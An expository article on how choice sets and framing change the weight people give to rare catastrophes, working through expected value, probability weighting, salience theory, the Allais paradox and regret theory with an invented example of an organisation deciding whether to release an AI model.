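# How alternatives and presentation change the weight given to rare catastrophes

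## Rare disasters, alternatives and descriptions

Some risky choices pair a likely, modest benefit with a very unlikely and very large loss. A homeowner who skips flood insurance saves the premium each year but has a small chance of losing the house in a flood. A space agency that launches on schedule, a regulator that licenses a vaccine and a company that releases an AI model can all face a similar gamble. Psychologists and economists who study such gambles have found that the weight people give a rare disaster depends on the other options available and on how the risk is described.

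### The parts of a risky choice

An *option* is something the decision-maker can do. A *state* is one way the world may turn out. A *payoff* is what an option yields in a given state, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. Each state fixes the payoff of every option at once. Each state also has a *probability* between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

Suppose an organisation has built a system and must either release or withhold it. The numbers below are invented.

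| State | Probability | Payoff of releasing | Payoff of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.999 | 10 | 0 |
| Disaster | 0.001 | −8,000 | 0 |

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Releasing the system has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 8,000 = 9.99 − 8 = 1.99, and withholding it has an expected value of 0. Someone who goes by expected value alone will therefore release it, although the ordinary benefit only narrowly outweighs the remote loss.

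Most people do not go by expected value alone. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes a choice between $800 for certain and an 85 percent chance of $1,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, $850, yet a large majority take the $800. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people are cautious in this way because they care about the subjective value of money, its *utility*, and each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. *Expected utility* is the same sum as expected value with utilities in place of payoffs. If state *s* has probability *p*ₛ and the option pays *x*ₛ in it, the expected utility is Σ *p*ₛ*u*(*x*ₛ), where *u* converts payoffs into utilities.

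Bernoulli's change keeps the probabilities as they are, but many later theories also replace each *p*ₛ with a *decision weight*, the weight an outcome receives in a choice, which may differ from its probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) theory of probability weighting, outcomes with small probabilities get weights larger than those probabilities. In salience theory, a state's weight depends on how sharply the options' payoffs differ in that state.

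### Believing, weighting and disliking

Suppose a manager refuses to release the system in the example. There are at least three explanations, and people often run them together.

The manager may overestimate the probability of the disaster. If she puts it at 0.002, she values releasing at 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 8,000 = −6.02, so she withholds. Or she may know that the probability is 0.001 but weight the disaster in her choice as though it were 0.002, which gives the same −6.02 without any false belief. Or she may know the probability and weight it correctly, but dislike the loss more than its size suggests. If losing 8,000 feels to her like losing 16,000, releasing comes to 9.99 − 16 = −6.01.

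In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, a survey of research on rare, high-impact events, Barberis describes two steps at which a distortion can enter. A person first judges how likely an event is, then decides what to do given that judgment. An event with a true probability of 0.001 might seem to have a probability of 0.002 and then receive a decision weight higher still. Barberis notes that people often mistake overweighting for a kind of overestimation. In the experiments behind the idea of overweighting, the experimenters told participants the odds, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain their choices. Overestimating a probability is a mistake, but Barberis thinks it is less clear that overweighting one is.

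Dislike of losses is a separate matter. Kahneman and Tversky use the term *loss aversion* for the tendency of a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. In one of their samples, most undergraduates would not risk $10 on a fair coin unless a win paid at least $30. Loss aversion only partly explains why people fear catastrophes. On Kahneman and Tversky's account, sensitivity also fades as losses grow, so the step from losing $100 to losing $200 feels larger than the step from losing $1,100 to losing $1,200. A loss of 8,000 would then feel less than 800 times as bad as a loss of 10. But if we apply Bernoulli's curve to a person's total wealth, each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. The two accounts therefore disagree about the very large losses at issue here.

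An observer often cannot tell which explanation applies from people's choices alone. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) explains why. If an experimenter tells people that an event has a 3 percent chance and they act as if it had a 7 percent chance, the cause cannot be a mistaken estimate. If a researcher outside the laboratory calculates a 3 percent chance and people act as if it were 7 percent, they may be overweighting the risk or they may have the wrong number in mind. When there is only one possible loss, as in the release example, the equations for overweighting and mistaken estimates are identical, so no amount of data on choices alone can separate them.

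Their method for distinguishing probability weighting from mistaken beliefs requires at least two possible losses, and options that differ in which loss is worse. In the standard modern version of probability weighting, the weight of a loss depends on its rank among the outcomes, while a mistaken belief about its probability does not. In their simulation, 5,000 customers each bought two insurance policies and picked a deductible for each, the part of a loss that the customer pays. When the simulated customers held wrong beliefs, their two deductibles were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). When they weighted probabilities, many picked matching deductibles, and the correlation was 0.70. The simulation shows that the two causes can produce different patterns of choices, but not which cause is at work in real customers.

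Even if the manager withholds the system regardless, the explanation matters once something changes. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018), a review of the evidence from real markets, gives the example of households that each face a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000. Every household would pay at least 1,000 for full insurance, although the expected loss is 500. Strongly curved utility could produce this demand, and so could milder curvature together with a decision weight of 10 percent on the loss. Both models fit the purchases equally well. But if a regulator then requires every policy to carry a deductible of 2,500, the model with curved utility alone predicts more buyers than the other. The choice of model may also change the verdict on the households' welfare. If the extra weight reflects a false belief, someone has to decide whether to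 judge the policy by the households' beliefs or by the actual odds.

Asking people directly about probability does not always show whether beliefs or decision weights explain their choices. In earlier experiments, people overestimated rare events when asked about them, yet chose as though the same events were less likely than they were. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (2019) re-examined this apparent paradox and found that people's choices did fit their beliefs, but that most participants wrongly thought they could detect and exploit patterns in a sequence that had none. On this reading, the apparent underweighting came from that mistaken belief rather than from an unusual decision weight.

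### The choice set and the frame

A decision's *context* consists of the choice set and the frame. The *choice set* is the options the decision-maker is comparing. The *frame* is one of several possible descriptions of those options and their consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how a choice can depend on the available alternatives. Erna, a dinner guest, is offered a fruit basket with only one apple left, and she politely declines it. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. The orange would change her choice between the apple and nothing, even though she wouldn't choose the orange itself.

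A theatre that charges 45 for a ticket online and 50 by telephone can frame the difference as a discount for booking online or a surcharge for booking by telephone. The prices are the same either way, but the surcharge looks like a penalty and the discount like a favour. Kahneman and Tversky note that a $20 bet on a coin can likewise be described as a gain or loss of $20, or as an even chance of ending up with one's present wealth plus or minus $20. People find the first description natural, but decision analysts customarily use the second.

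In the release example, someone might change the choice set by adding a third option, such as releasing the system to a few users first. They might change the frame by writing that 999 releases in 1,000 go well instead of that one in 1,000 ends in disaster. Neither change affects the payoffs or probabilities for releasing and withholding.

Two principles of rational choice imply that neither change should alter the ranking of releasing and withholding. For frames, it is *invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Kahneman and Tversky give a practical test. If people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them side by side, they should make the same choice whichever one they see alone. A memo that adds a new fact about the risk presents a different problem, so a reader who changes her mind after reading it does not violate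 invariance.

The principle for choice sets is that adding an option that nobody then chooses should not reverse the ranking of the others. The encyclopedia calls a formal version of this *property α*. Let *A* be a set of options, *B* a smaller set within it, and *C*(*A*) whatever the person chooses from *A*. Then anything in *C*(*A*) that also belongs to *B* should be among the person's choices from *B*; in symbols, *B* ∩ *C*(*A*) ⊆ *C*(*B*). Suppose the organisation would release the system when its only alternative is to withhold it. If someone then proposes a limited release, the organisation may switch to that option, but it would break the rule if it rejected the limited release and withheld the system.

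Erna breaks the rule, but it is hard to say that she has done anything wrong. Taking the apple is rude when it is the last piece of fruit but not when it is one of two, so "the apple" means something different in the two situations. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can establish whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices to the person's aims, values or norms. Invariance has firmer defenders. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, hold that it is essential to rationality and that people violate it anyway. They conclude that no single theory can both prescribe good choices and describe actual ones. Showing that a choice violates one of these rules therefore does not establish that the choice is an error.

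### What makes rare catastrophes a hard case

Context can affect choices about theatre tickets and fruit. With rare catastrophes there is less to hold it in check.

An organisation can learn little from experience about the probability of a rare disaster. In the example, releasing breaks even when that probability is about 0.00125, only a quarter above the assumed 0.001. Suppose the organisation has released 100 similar systems without a disaster, and the releases are independent of one another. That record has a 90 percent chance of occurring if the true probability is 0.001 and an 82 percent chance if it is 0.002, so it is weak evidence about whether the gamble is worth taking. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below the break-even point, the organisation would need about 2,400 releases in a row without a disaster. If the true probability is 0.001, it has only about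 a 9 percent chance of getting through that many.

The probability is therefore usually an estimate, and people's estimates for rare events can be too high or too low. Barberis suggests that both errors may come from the *availability heuristic*, which is judging how likely something is by how easily one can recall instances of it. Plane crashes receive heavy coverage and leave vivid memories, so people tend to overestimate how likely they are. Before 2008, few people could recall conditions like those of 2005 or 2006 turning quickly into a full financial crisis, and many seem to have underestimated the chance of one.

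The size of the loss also makes the expected value of 1.99 a poor guide to what an organisation will experience, because one disaster in the example wipes out the gains from 800 successful releases. If an organisation makes 1,000 independent releases and can carry on after a disaster, it has about a 37 percent chance of no disaster and a total gain of 10,000. It has about the same chance of exactly one disaster, which reduces the gain to 1,990. In the remaining 26 percent of cases, it has two or more disasters and loses at least 6,020. An organisation that makes the decision only once, or that a single disaster would destroy, cannot rely on receiving the average.

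People's decision weights are also least steady for very low probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people either grossly overweight these probabilities or neglect them altogether. In the release example, given the same table, a manager who neglects the disaster values releasing at 10, while one who only doubles its weight values releasing at −6.02.

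## Theory: salience and the contrast between options

Salience theory is meant to predict from the options themselves whether someone will overweight a rare disaster or neglect it. In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) propose that people compare the options' payoffs state by state and put extra weight on the states where the payoffs contrast most sharply. They call a person who chooses this way a *local thinker*. The local thinker knows the true probabilities and, in the basic version, values money in proportion to its amount, so a loss of 8,000 counts for 800 times as much as a loss of 10. The local thinker therefore differs from someone who goes by expected value only in the decision weights.

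### How sharply a state stands out

Each state has a *salience*, σ(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are the two options' payoffs in that state. Bordalo and colleagues impose three conditions on σ.

*Ordering* means that a wider gap between payoffs is more salient than a narrower one that lies inside it, so 30 against 0 stands out more than 20 against 10. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that adding the same amount to two positive payoffs makes the state less salient, so 20 against 10 stands out more than 1,020 against 1,010. *Reflection* means that these comparisons also hold for losses, so losing 20 against losing 10 stands out more than losing 1,020 against losing 1,010.

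Many functions meet these conditions. The one that Bordalo and colleagues use for illustration is

σ(*x*, *y*) = |*x* − *y*| / (|*x*| + |*y*| + θ),

where θ is a positive constant in the same units as the payoffs. The top of the fraction is the gap between the payoffs, and the bottom grows with their size. With θ = 0.1, 20 against 10 has a salience of 0.33, and 1,020 against 1,010 has one of about 0.005. Any sizeable payoff set against zero comes out close to 1. The value is 0.990 for 10 against 0 and 0.99999 for −8,000 against 0, which will matter below.

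### From salience to decision weights

The local thinker ranks the states by salience, with rank 1 for the most salient and a shared rank for ties. Each step down the ranking multiplies a state's weight by δ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If state *s* has probability *p*ₛ and rank *k*ₛ, its decision weight is

*p*ₛδ^*k*ₛ / Σᵣ *p*ᵣδ^*k*ᵣ.

The denominator sums over all the states so that the weights add up to 1. At δ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. As δ approaches 0, the local thinker attends only to the most salient state. Bordalo and colleagues report that δ of about 0.7 and θ of about 0.1 fit the choices in their experiments, though they offer these values as a reference point, not a formal estimate.

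With two options, a state has the same salience for both, so the sums underneath cancel. If *x*ₛ and *y*ₛ are the two payoffs in state *s*, the local thinker prefers the option paying *x*ₛ whenever

Σ δ^*k*ₛ *p*ₛ(*x*ₛ − *y*ₛ) > 0.

The formula multiplies the payoff gap in each state by the state's probability, discounts it by the state's salience rank and adds up the results. This total is the *score* used in the calculations below. The discount factor is 1 for the most salient state, δ for the next and δ² for the one after that. This scaling affects the size of the score but never its sign.

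A state in which both options pay the same contributes nothing to the score. Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs also changes nothing, because both parts have the same salience and rank. The theory therefore predicts that *event splitting*, which is displaying one outcome as several entries without changing its total probability, has no effect.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices that expected utility cannot explain. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 0.33 chance of $2,500, a 0.66 chance of $2,400 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 0.34 chance of $2,400 and a 0.33 chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Most now take the chance of $2,500.

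Both options in the original problem include a 0.66 chance of $2,400. The other problem differs only in that this 0.66 chance pays nothing. Because both options share this part, expected utility theory implies that changing it should not affect the choice.

With the certain $2,400 on offer, there are three states.

| Probability | Gamble pays | Certain option pays | Salience (θ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
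| 0.01 | 0 | 2,400 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 0.02 |
| 0.66 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The local thinker ranks the 1% chance of getting nothing as most salient. The gamble's score is −0.01 × 2,400 + δ × 0.33 × 100, or −24 + 33δ. If δ is below 24/33, about 0.73, the score is negative and the local thinker takes the certain money. For someone with δ = 1, the score is 9, so they take the gamble.

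When neither gamble has a certain payoff, Bordalo and colleagues assume that people treat the two as independent, like draws from separate urns. In the most salient state, the riskier gamble pays 2,500 and the other pays nothing (probability 0.33 × 0.66). In the next, the riskier gamble pays nothing and the other pays 2,400 (0.67 × 0.34). In the third, both pay (0.33 × 0.34), and in the last, neither does. The riskier gamble's score is 544.5 − 546.72δ + 11.22δ², which is positive for every δ between 0 and 1. A local thinker with δ below 0.73 therefore makes both common choices. At δ = 0.7, the second score is 167 but the first is only −0.9, so the paradox barely appears at this reference value.

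The explanation compares payoffs state by state, so it makes a prediction that expected utility and Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory do not. Suppose a single draw settles both gambles, so the shared 0.66 part falls in the same state for each. The score is then −24 + 33δ whether that part pays 2,400 or nothing, and the paradox should vanish. A change in choice caused only by which payoffs of two options occur in the same state is a *correlation effect*, and experimenters have looked for it directly. Regret theory, an older account in which people dislike discovering that they chose the worse option, also allows for this effect.

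Allais's other well-known problem bears more directly on small probabilities. Most people prefer a 0.9 chance of $3,000 to a 0.45 chance of $6,000, but they prefer a 0.001 chance of $6,000 to a 0.002 chance of $3,000. In both problems, the larger prize is twice the smaller one and half as likely. A local thinker ranks the states in the same order both times, with $6,000 against $0 as the most salient, so a change of ranking cannot explain the switch. For gambles of this form, the local thinker takes the safer one when its chance of paying is at least 2/(2 + δ), which is 0.74 at δ = 0.7. The 0.9 chance is above this threshold and the 0.002 chance is far below it. The same salience ranking therefore has a much larger effect when the chances of winning are small.

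### Why rare states get the largest distortions

The reason is in the theory's first proposition. A state's *distortion factor*, ω, is its decision weight divided by its probability, so a factor of 1 means no distortion. Because the decision weights add up to 1, the probability-weighted average of the factors is also 1. A state with a probability of 0.9 makes up most of that average, so its factor cannot be far from 1, but a rare state's factor can be.

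Bordalo and colleagues prove this by raising one state's probability *p* by a small proportion *h* and reducing the other probabilities proportionally so that the total stays 1. The state's factor ω then changes by −*h* × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × ω(ω − 1). This lowers a factor above 1 and raises a factor below 1, so a state's factor moves closer to 1 as the state becomes more probable. With two states and δ = 0.7, the factors are as follows.

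| Probability of the state | Factor if it is the more salient state | Factor if it is the less salient state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

So a low probability does not by itself lead to overweighting. Suppose that releasing the system loses 8,000 in a disaster, but withholding it would lose 7,900 in the same state, perhaps because some other system would fail in the same way. The contrast between −8,000 and −7,900 has a salience of only 0.006, so the ordinary benefit of 10 against 0 now stands out more. Although the loss is as large as before, the local thinker gives the disaster a weight of about 0.0007 instead of 0.001 because the alternative has a similar loss.

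The factors also have an upper limit. With two states, the factor for a salient disaster is 1/[*p* + δ(1 − *p*)], which approaches 1/δ as the disaster becomes rarer. At δ = 0.7 the limit is 1.4286, and the factor is already 1.428 for a disaster with a probability of 0.001. A one-in-a-million disaster gets almost the same factor, so its weight is about a thousandth of the more likely disaster's. With three ranks the limit rises to 1/δ², about 2.04. These distortions are modest compared with the gross overweighting or outright neglect that Kahneman and Tversky observed. Reproducing those extremes would require a much lower δ or many more states.

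### The release decision with a safe alternative

In the original release example, withholding pays 0 whether or not there is a disaster. The disaster is the more salient state, at 0.99999 against 0.990. Releasing therefore scores

0.7 × 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 8,000 = 6.993 − 8 = −1.007.

The local thinker withholds, although releasing has an expected value of 1.99. A local thinker with δ above about 0.80 would release.

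For any choice of this form, the local thinker accepts the risk only if the expected benefit is at least 1/δ times the expected loss. At δ = 0.7, the benefit must be at least 1.43 times the loss. Here it is 1.25 times the loss (9.99 against 8), so the local thinker rejects the risk. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.7 reduces the break-even probability of disaster from about 1 in 801 to about 1 in 1,144.

When the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, as in the release example, loss aversion would favour caution, as salience does. The two can conflict when the gain is larger. In their *Online Appendix*, Bordalo and colleagues consider a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, which many people refuse. The gain is the more salient outcome, so salience alone would make the bet more attractive. A local thinker refuses it only if losses count for more than 2/δ times as much as gains, or about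 2.9 times at δ = 0.7. The appendix also describes an optional condition under which losses are more salient than gains of the same size, but the calculations here do not use it.

### The release decision with a rival's system in use

Suppose instead that withholding leaves a rival's system in use, and that the rival's system has a 0.0005 chance of a disaster that would cause the organisation a loss of 8,000. That disaster occurs only in states where the organisation's own release would not fail. Releasing displaces the rival's system and prevents its failure, but the ordinary benefit falls from 10 to 6.

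| State | Probability | Payoff of releasing | Payoff of withholding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's system would fail | 0.0005 | 6 | −8,000 | 8,006 |
| Own system would fail | 0.001 | −8,000 | 0 | −8,000 |
| Neither would fail | 0.9985 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Releasing has an expected value of 0.999 × 6 − 8 = −2.006, and withholding has an expected value of −0.0005 × 8,000 = −4. The difference is 1.994, almost exactly the same as before. Someone who goes by expected value releases the system in both situations.

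The local thinker changes sides. The range from −8,000 to 6 contains the range from −8,000 to 0, so by ordering the rival's failure is the most salient state. The organisation's own failure comes second and the uneventful state third. Releasing scores

0.0005 × 8,006 − 0.7 × 0.001 × 8,000 + 0.49 × 0.9985 × 6 = 4.003 − 5.6 + 2.936 = 1.339.

The local thinker now releases at any value of δ, because the score never falls below about 1.33. The most salient outcome is now a disaster that could happen if the organisation doesn't release, even though it is only half as likely as the organisation's own disaster.

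### Do the results depend on ranks?

An obvious objection to the safe-alternative result is that ranking second in salience reduces the ordinary outcome's relative weight by 30 percent, even though it is only 1 percent less salient than the disaster.

Bordalo and colleagues raised this concern themselves, noting that ranking can give very different weights to states of similar salience. Splitting a state and slightly altering its payoffs could therefore change a choice substantially, and in problems with many states people would in effect ignore those that were only slightly less salient. They kept the ranks for simplicity and said that none of their own results came from these effects. They also suggested a smooth alternative in which the odds between two states depend on the difference in their salience.

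Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2017), in *Local Thinking and Skewness Preferences*, formalized that suggestion by multiplying each probability by δ^(−σ) and rescaling. At δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1, the ordinary outcome in the safe-alternative case keeps 99.6 percent of its weight relative to the disaster. Releasing scores 0.9965 × 9.99 − 8 = 1.955 in that case and 1.959 when the rival's system is in use. The local thinker releases in both cases, and the reversal disappears, because every contrast with zero is almost equally salient.

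The model still produces the Allais paradox after the same change. When one option is a certain $2,400, the contrast between 0 and 2,400 has a salience of 1.00, while the contrast between 2,500 and 2,400 has a salience of only 0.02. Under smooth weights, the gamble scores −0.73 against the certain option, so the local thinker takes the certain $2,400. When neither option is certain, the riskier gamble scores 5.7, so the local thinker chooses it, as most people do in both cases.

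A larger θ would restore the reversal in the release example, but it would have to be about 17, which is more than the ordinary benefit. θ is in the same units as the payoffs, and Bordalo and colleagues fitted it to choices over dollars, so their fitted value would be negligible for an organisation whose ordinary benefit runs to thousands or millions. Without θ, every contrast with zero would have a salience of exactly 1, so the two states of the safe-alternative case would tie, and even a local thinker who used ranks would release the system.

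### Counting from a different zero

Salience depends on how people count the payoffs, so framing can change it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One saves 200 people for certain. The other is a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When people count lives saved, the most salient state is the one in which the gamble saves nobody and the certain response saves 200. At δ = 0.7 the gamble scores −133.3 + 93.3 = −40, so the local thinker takes the certain response. When they count deaths, the most salient state is the one in which nobody dies under the gamble and 400 die under the certain response. The gamble then scores 133.3 − 93.3 = 40, so the local thinker takes it. Most people do switch this way, and the calculation gives the same switch under smooth weights.

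A similar change affects the release example. Suppose the organisation earns 100 from its existing products whatever it does, and its managers include that sum in every payoff. The ordinary outcome becomes 110 against 100 and the disaster −7,900 against 100. Every gap stays the same, as does the difference in expected value, but the salience of 110 against 100 is just 0.048. Under smooth weights, releasing now scores −0.887 against the safe alternative and 0.241 against the rival's system, so the reversal returns.

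Another continuous version, from Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's *Salience and Skewness Preferences* (2020), gives a different answer. It makes each state's weight proportional to its probability times σ itself, without δ. The table shows the score for releasing under all three versions. The local thinker releases if the score is positive.

| How salience affects the weights | The 100 | Safe alternative | Rival's system in use |
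|---|---|---|---|
| By rank | Included or not | −1.007 | 1.339 |
| Smoothly, through δ^(−σ) | Not included | 1.955 | 1.959 |
| Smoothly, through δ^(−σ) | Included | −0.887 | 0.241 |
| In proportion to σ | Not included | 1.891 | 1.896 |
| In proportion to σ | Included | −7.524 | −3.823 |

If weights are proportional to σ and the 100 is included, a benefit of 10 on top of 100 gets almost no weight, and the local thinker withholds in both situations. The theory thus allows a dangerous alternative to tip a decision towards release, but whether it does depends on the weighting formula and on where people start counting. An observer could not determine either from the options alone.

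### Later work on continuous weights

In 2016, Kontek identified a further problem that ranks cause. A theory of choice normally assigns every gamble a *certainty equivalent*, the certain sum that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, but with rank-based weights there may be no such sum.

Suppose a local thinker with δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 must choose between a 2 percent chance of 100 and a certain sum. If the sum is below about 2.19, winning is the more salient outcome, and the local thinker values the gamble at 2.83. If the sum is larger, getting nothing is more salient, and the value drops to 1.41. At 2.19, the two outcomes are equally salient and the value is 2. The local thinker therefore prefers the gamble to any sum below 2.19 and prefers any sum above 2.19 to the gamble, but is never indifferent. Kontek also found that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one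 can lower a gamble's value if the better outcome is less salient.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020) proved that continuous weights avoid both difficulties. Every gamble then has exactly one certainty equivalent, and improving the gamble raises it. With their weights, the 2 percent chance of 100 is worth about 2.01. In *Salience*, a 2021 review of the field, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer accept that the missing certainty equivalents are a pitfall of ranking, and they now state the theory in a general form in which a state's weight rises with its own salience.

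Overweighting is still limited when the weights are continuous. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster assume that salience has an upper limit and never falls to zero, so one state's weight can exceed another's only by a limited factor. They then make a risk more and more lopsided while keeping its average and its variance, a measure of spread, the same. With the variance fixed, a rare loss can grow only about tenfold when its probability falls a hundredfold, so the expected loss shrinks. A limited overweighting factor cannot make up for that, and the amount that the local thinker would pay to avoid the risk, beyond its expected cost, eventually falls towards zero. The result does not cover disasters whose size stays fixed or grows faster than this as their probability falls.

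### Three or more options

For choices among more than two options, the *Online Appendix* redefines contrast by comparing an option's payoff in each state with the average payoff of the other options in that state. A state can then be much more salient for one option than for another. The simple score no longer works, so the local thinker multiplies each option's payoffs by that option's own decision weights, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total.

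Every option affects the averages, so an option that nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the others. The safe-alternative case, with a disaster probability of 0.001, shows this when a third option is added, a rushed release that skips some testing. The rushed release pays 12 if all goes well and loses 16,000 in the disaster. The other two options' average payoff in the disaster is now −8,000 when the ordinary release is evaluated, which equals the ordinary release's own payoff. Its contrast in the disaster is therefore zero, and the disaster becomes its less salient state. At δ = 0.7, the rank-based values are 4.39 for the ordinary release, 0 for withholding and −10.86 for the rushed release. The local thinker who withheld when there were only two options now chooses the ordinary release.

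This breaks property α, the rule that removing an option nobody would choose should leave the choice unchanged. The violation also does not depend on ranking. If the probability of disaster rises to 0.0013, the ordinary release has an expected value of −0.41. Under smooth weights, the local thinker then withholds when there are two options, but chooses the ordinary release when the rushed one is added. The disaster is just as likely and as severe as before, but it stands out less beside a worse one.

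Choices between two options at a time can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because each pairing makes different contrasts salient. When all three options are available together, the theory again predicts a definite choice.

### What the theory takes as given

Bordalo and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the probability of every state, and they leave *ambiguity*, in which people do not know the odds, to future work. This seriously limits the theory's application to rare catastrophes, because their probabilities are usually rough estimates. A manager who believes that the chance of disaster is between 0.0005 and 0.002 has to settle on a single number before she can use the theory to calculate a weight.

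The theory also takes the set of options as given. In the rival example, the local thinker withholds if she thinks of withholding as a payoff of 0, and releases if she thinks of it as leaving the rival's system in use. The theory predicts her choice under each comparison, but not which comparison she will make. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that people may consider only some of the available options, or may compare an option with something they cannot choose. For instance, when someone prices a gamble on its own, Bordalo and colleagues assume the person compares it with having nothing.

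The theory sometimes needs an extra assumption to avoid an absurd prediction. Suppose that one gamble pays the number rolled on a die, and another pays 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1 for rolls of 1 to 6. The two are equally good, but the state in which the first pays 6 and the second pays 1 stands out, so a local thinker would prefer the first. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people notice the rearrangement and discard one of the gambles before comparing payoffs.

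The 2012 theory also leaves out prior experience and the details of presentation. In the 2021 review, Bordalo and colleagues add surprise and prominence as sources of salience. A payoff can attract attention through surprise, because it differs from what a person remembers as normal, or through prominence, because a description displays it openly. People may fail to recall a consequence that the description omits, and on average they then give it too little weight. For example, a manager reading a memo on withholding that never mentions the rival's system could leave the rival's possible disaster out of the comparison, even if they would recognise the danger if someone pointed it out.

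## Theory: regret, focusing, probability weighting and neglect

In salience theory, the alternatives determine whether a rare disaster gets too much weight or too little. In other theories, its weight depends on its probability, the regret a person expects to feel, the range of available outcomes, or whether the disaster comes to mind at all. Applied to the release decision, the theories give the disaster different weights and sometimes imply different choices about whether to release.

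### Probability weighting

The standard version of probability weighting is *cumulative prospect theory*, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of their 1979 *prospect theory*. In this theory, an outcome's decision weight depends on its probability and its rank among the same option's outcomes, but not on the other options.

To weight a loss, we take the probability of losing at least that much, convert it with a function *w*, and subtract the converted probability of losing more. Tversky and Kahneman used

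*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. With γ = 1 there would be no distortion. The disaster in the release example is the worst possible outcome, so there is nothing to subtract and its weight is *w*(0.001), or about 0.0084. That is some eight times its probability. Their estimate for gains, 0.61, reduces the weight of the ordinary outcome from 0.999 to 0.977. If values are proportional to money, releasing is worth

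0.977 × 10 − 0.0084 × 8,000 ≈ −57.6.

Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and that people become less sensitive to changes as amounts grow. With those estimates included, releasing is worth −44.1, so the person still withholds.

A local thinker with δ = 0.7 and two states never gives a disaster a weight of more than about 1.43 times its probability. Under probability weighting, this multiple grows as the disaster becomes rarer, reaching 72 for a one-in-a-million disaster. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights and linear values, a person will release only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 1,144 for the local thinker.

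The theories can make different predictions about whether someone buys insurance. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI safety, gives the example of a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 and a premium of 15. The expected loss is 10. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, the person treats the risk as a loss of about 40 and buys the policy. The local thinker treats it as a loss of at most 14.2 and declines.

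These weights for very rare events are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their 1992 function to the choices of 25 graduate students, and none of those choices involved a probability between 0 and 0.01. Their 1979 function was not well behaved near zero, because some people ignore very unlikely events. The 1992 function is smooth near zero and always overweights a rare disaster that is an option's worst outcome, so it cannot describe people who ignore such disasters.

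Rank matters when there are several possible losses. The 1979 theory converted each probability into a weight separately. Using *w* that way would give ten slightly different losses, each with a probability of 0.001, a combined weight of 0.084, while a single loss with a probability of 0.01 would get 0.040. A person might then prefer the single loss even if it were a little larger than any of the ten. Cumulative weights prevent this and overweight the most extreme outcomes most. If releasing also carried a 0.001 chance of losing 100, that smaller loss would get a weight of about 0.005.

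The rival's system made the rank-based local thinker release, but it does not have that effect here. With an ordinary benefit of 6, releasing is worth −61.5. Withholding carries a 0.0005 chance of losing 8,000 and is worth −41.9. The rival's disaster is half as likely as the organisation's own, but its weight is only 38 percent smaller. Both options look very bad to the person, who withholds even though releasing has the higher expected value.

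Under prospect theory, wording can still change a choice, because people measure gains and losses from a *reference point*, often the status quo, and a description can shift that point. But if the reference point is fixed, an option has the same value whether someone chooses it from a pair or prices it alone. The theory therefore cannot explain *preference reversals*, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

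### Regret

Loomes and Sugden, and separately Bell, proposed *regret theory* in 1982. A manager who releases the system and sees it fail will compare the result with what withholding would have brought, and feel regret. If the release goes well, the same comparison brings *rejoicing*. The theory assumes that people perceive the probabilities correctly and anticipate these feelings when they choose, so a disaster gets its extra influence from the regret it would cause.

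In the original version, a person prefers the option paying *x*ₛ to the one paying *y*ₛ when

Σ *p*ₛ*Q*(*c*(*x*ₛ) − *c*(*y*ₛ)) > 0.

Here *c* is the satisfaction a payoff would bring if the person received it without having chosen it, and *Q* exaggerates large differences relative to small ones. Herweg and Müller (2019) discuss a common form of *Q* in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*. It raises the size of each difference to a power *r* and keeps its sign. An *r* above 1 means the person is averse to large regrets.

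Suppose *c* is proportional to money. Against the safe alternative, releasing scores 0.999 × 10^*r* − 0.001 × 8,000^*r*. The score is 1.99 at *r* = 1, turns negative once *r* passes about 1.03, and reaches −7.1 at *r* = 1.1. At *r* = 1.1, the disaster's weight relative to the ordinary outcome is 1.95 times what it is in the expected value. This factor rises to 28 at *r* = 1.5, and it grows without limit as the loss grows.

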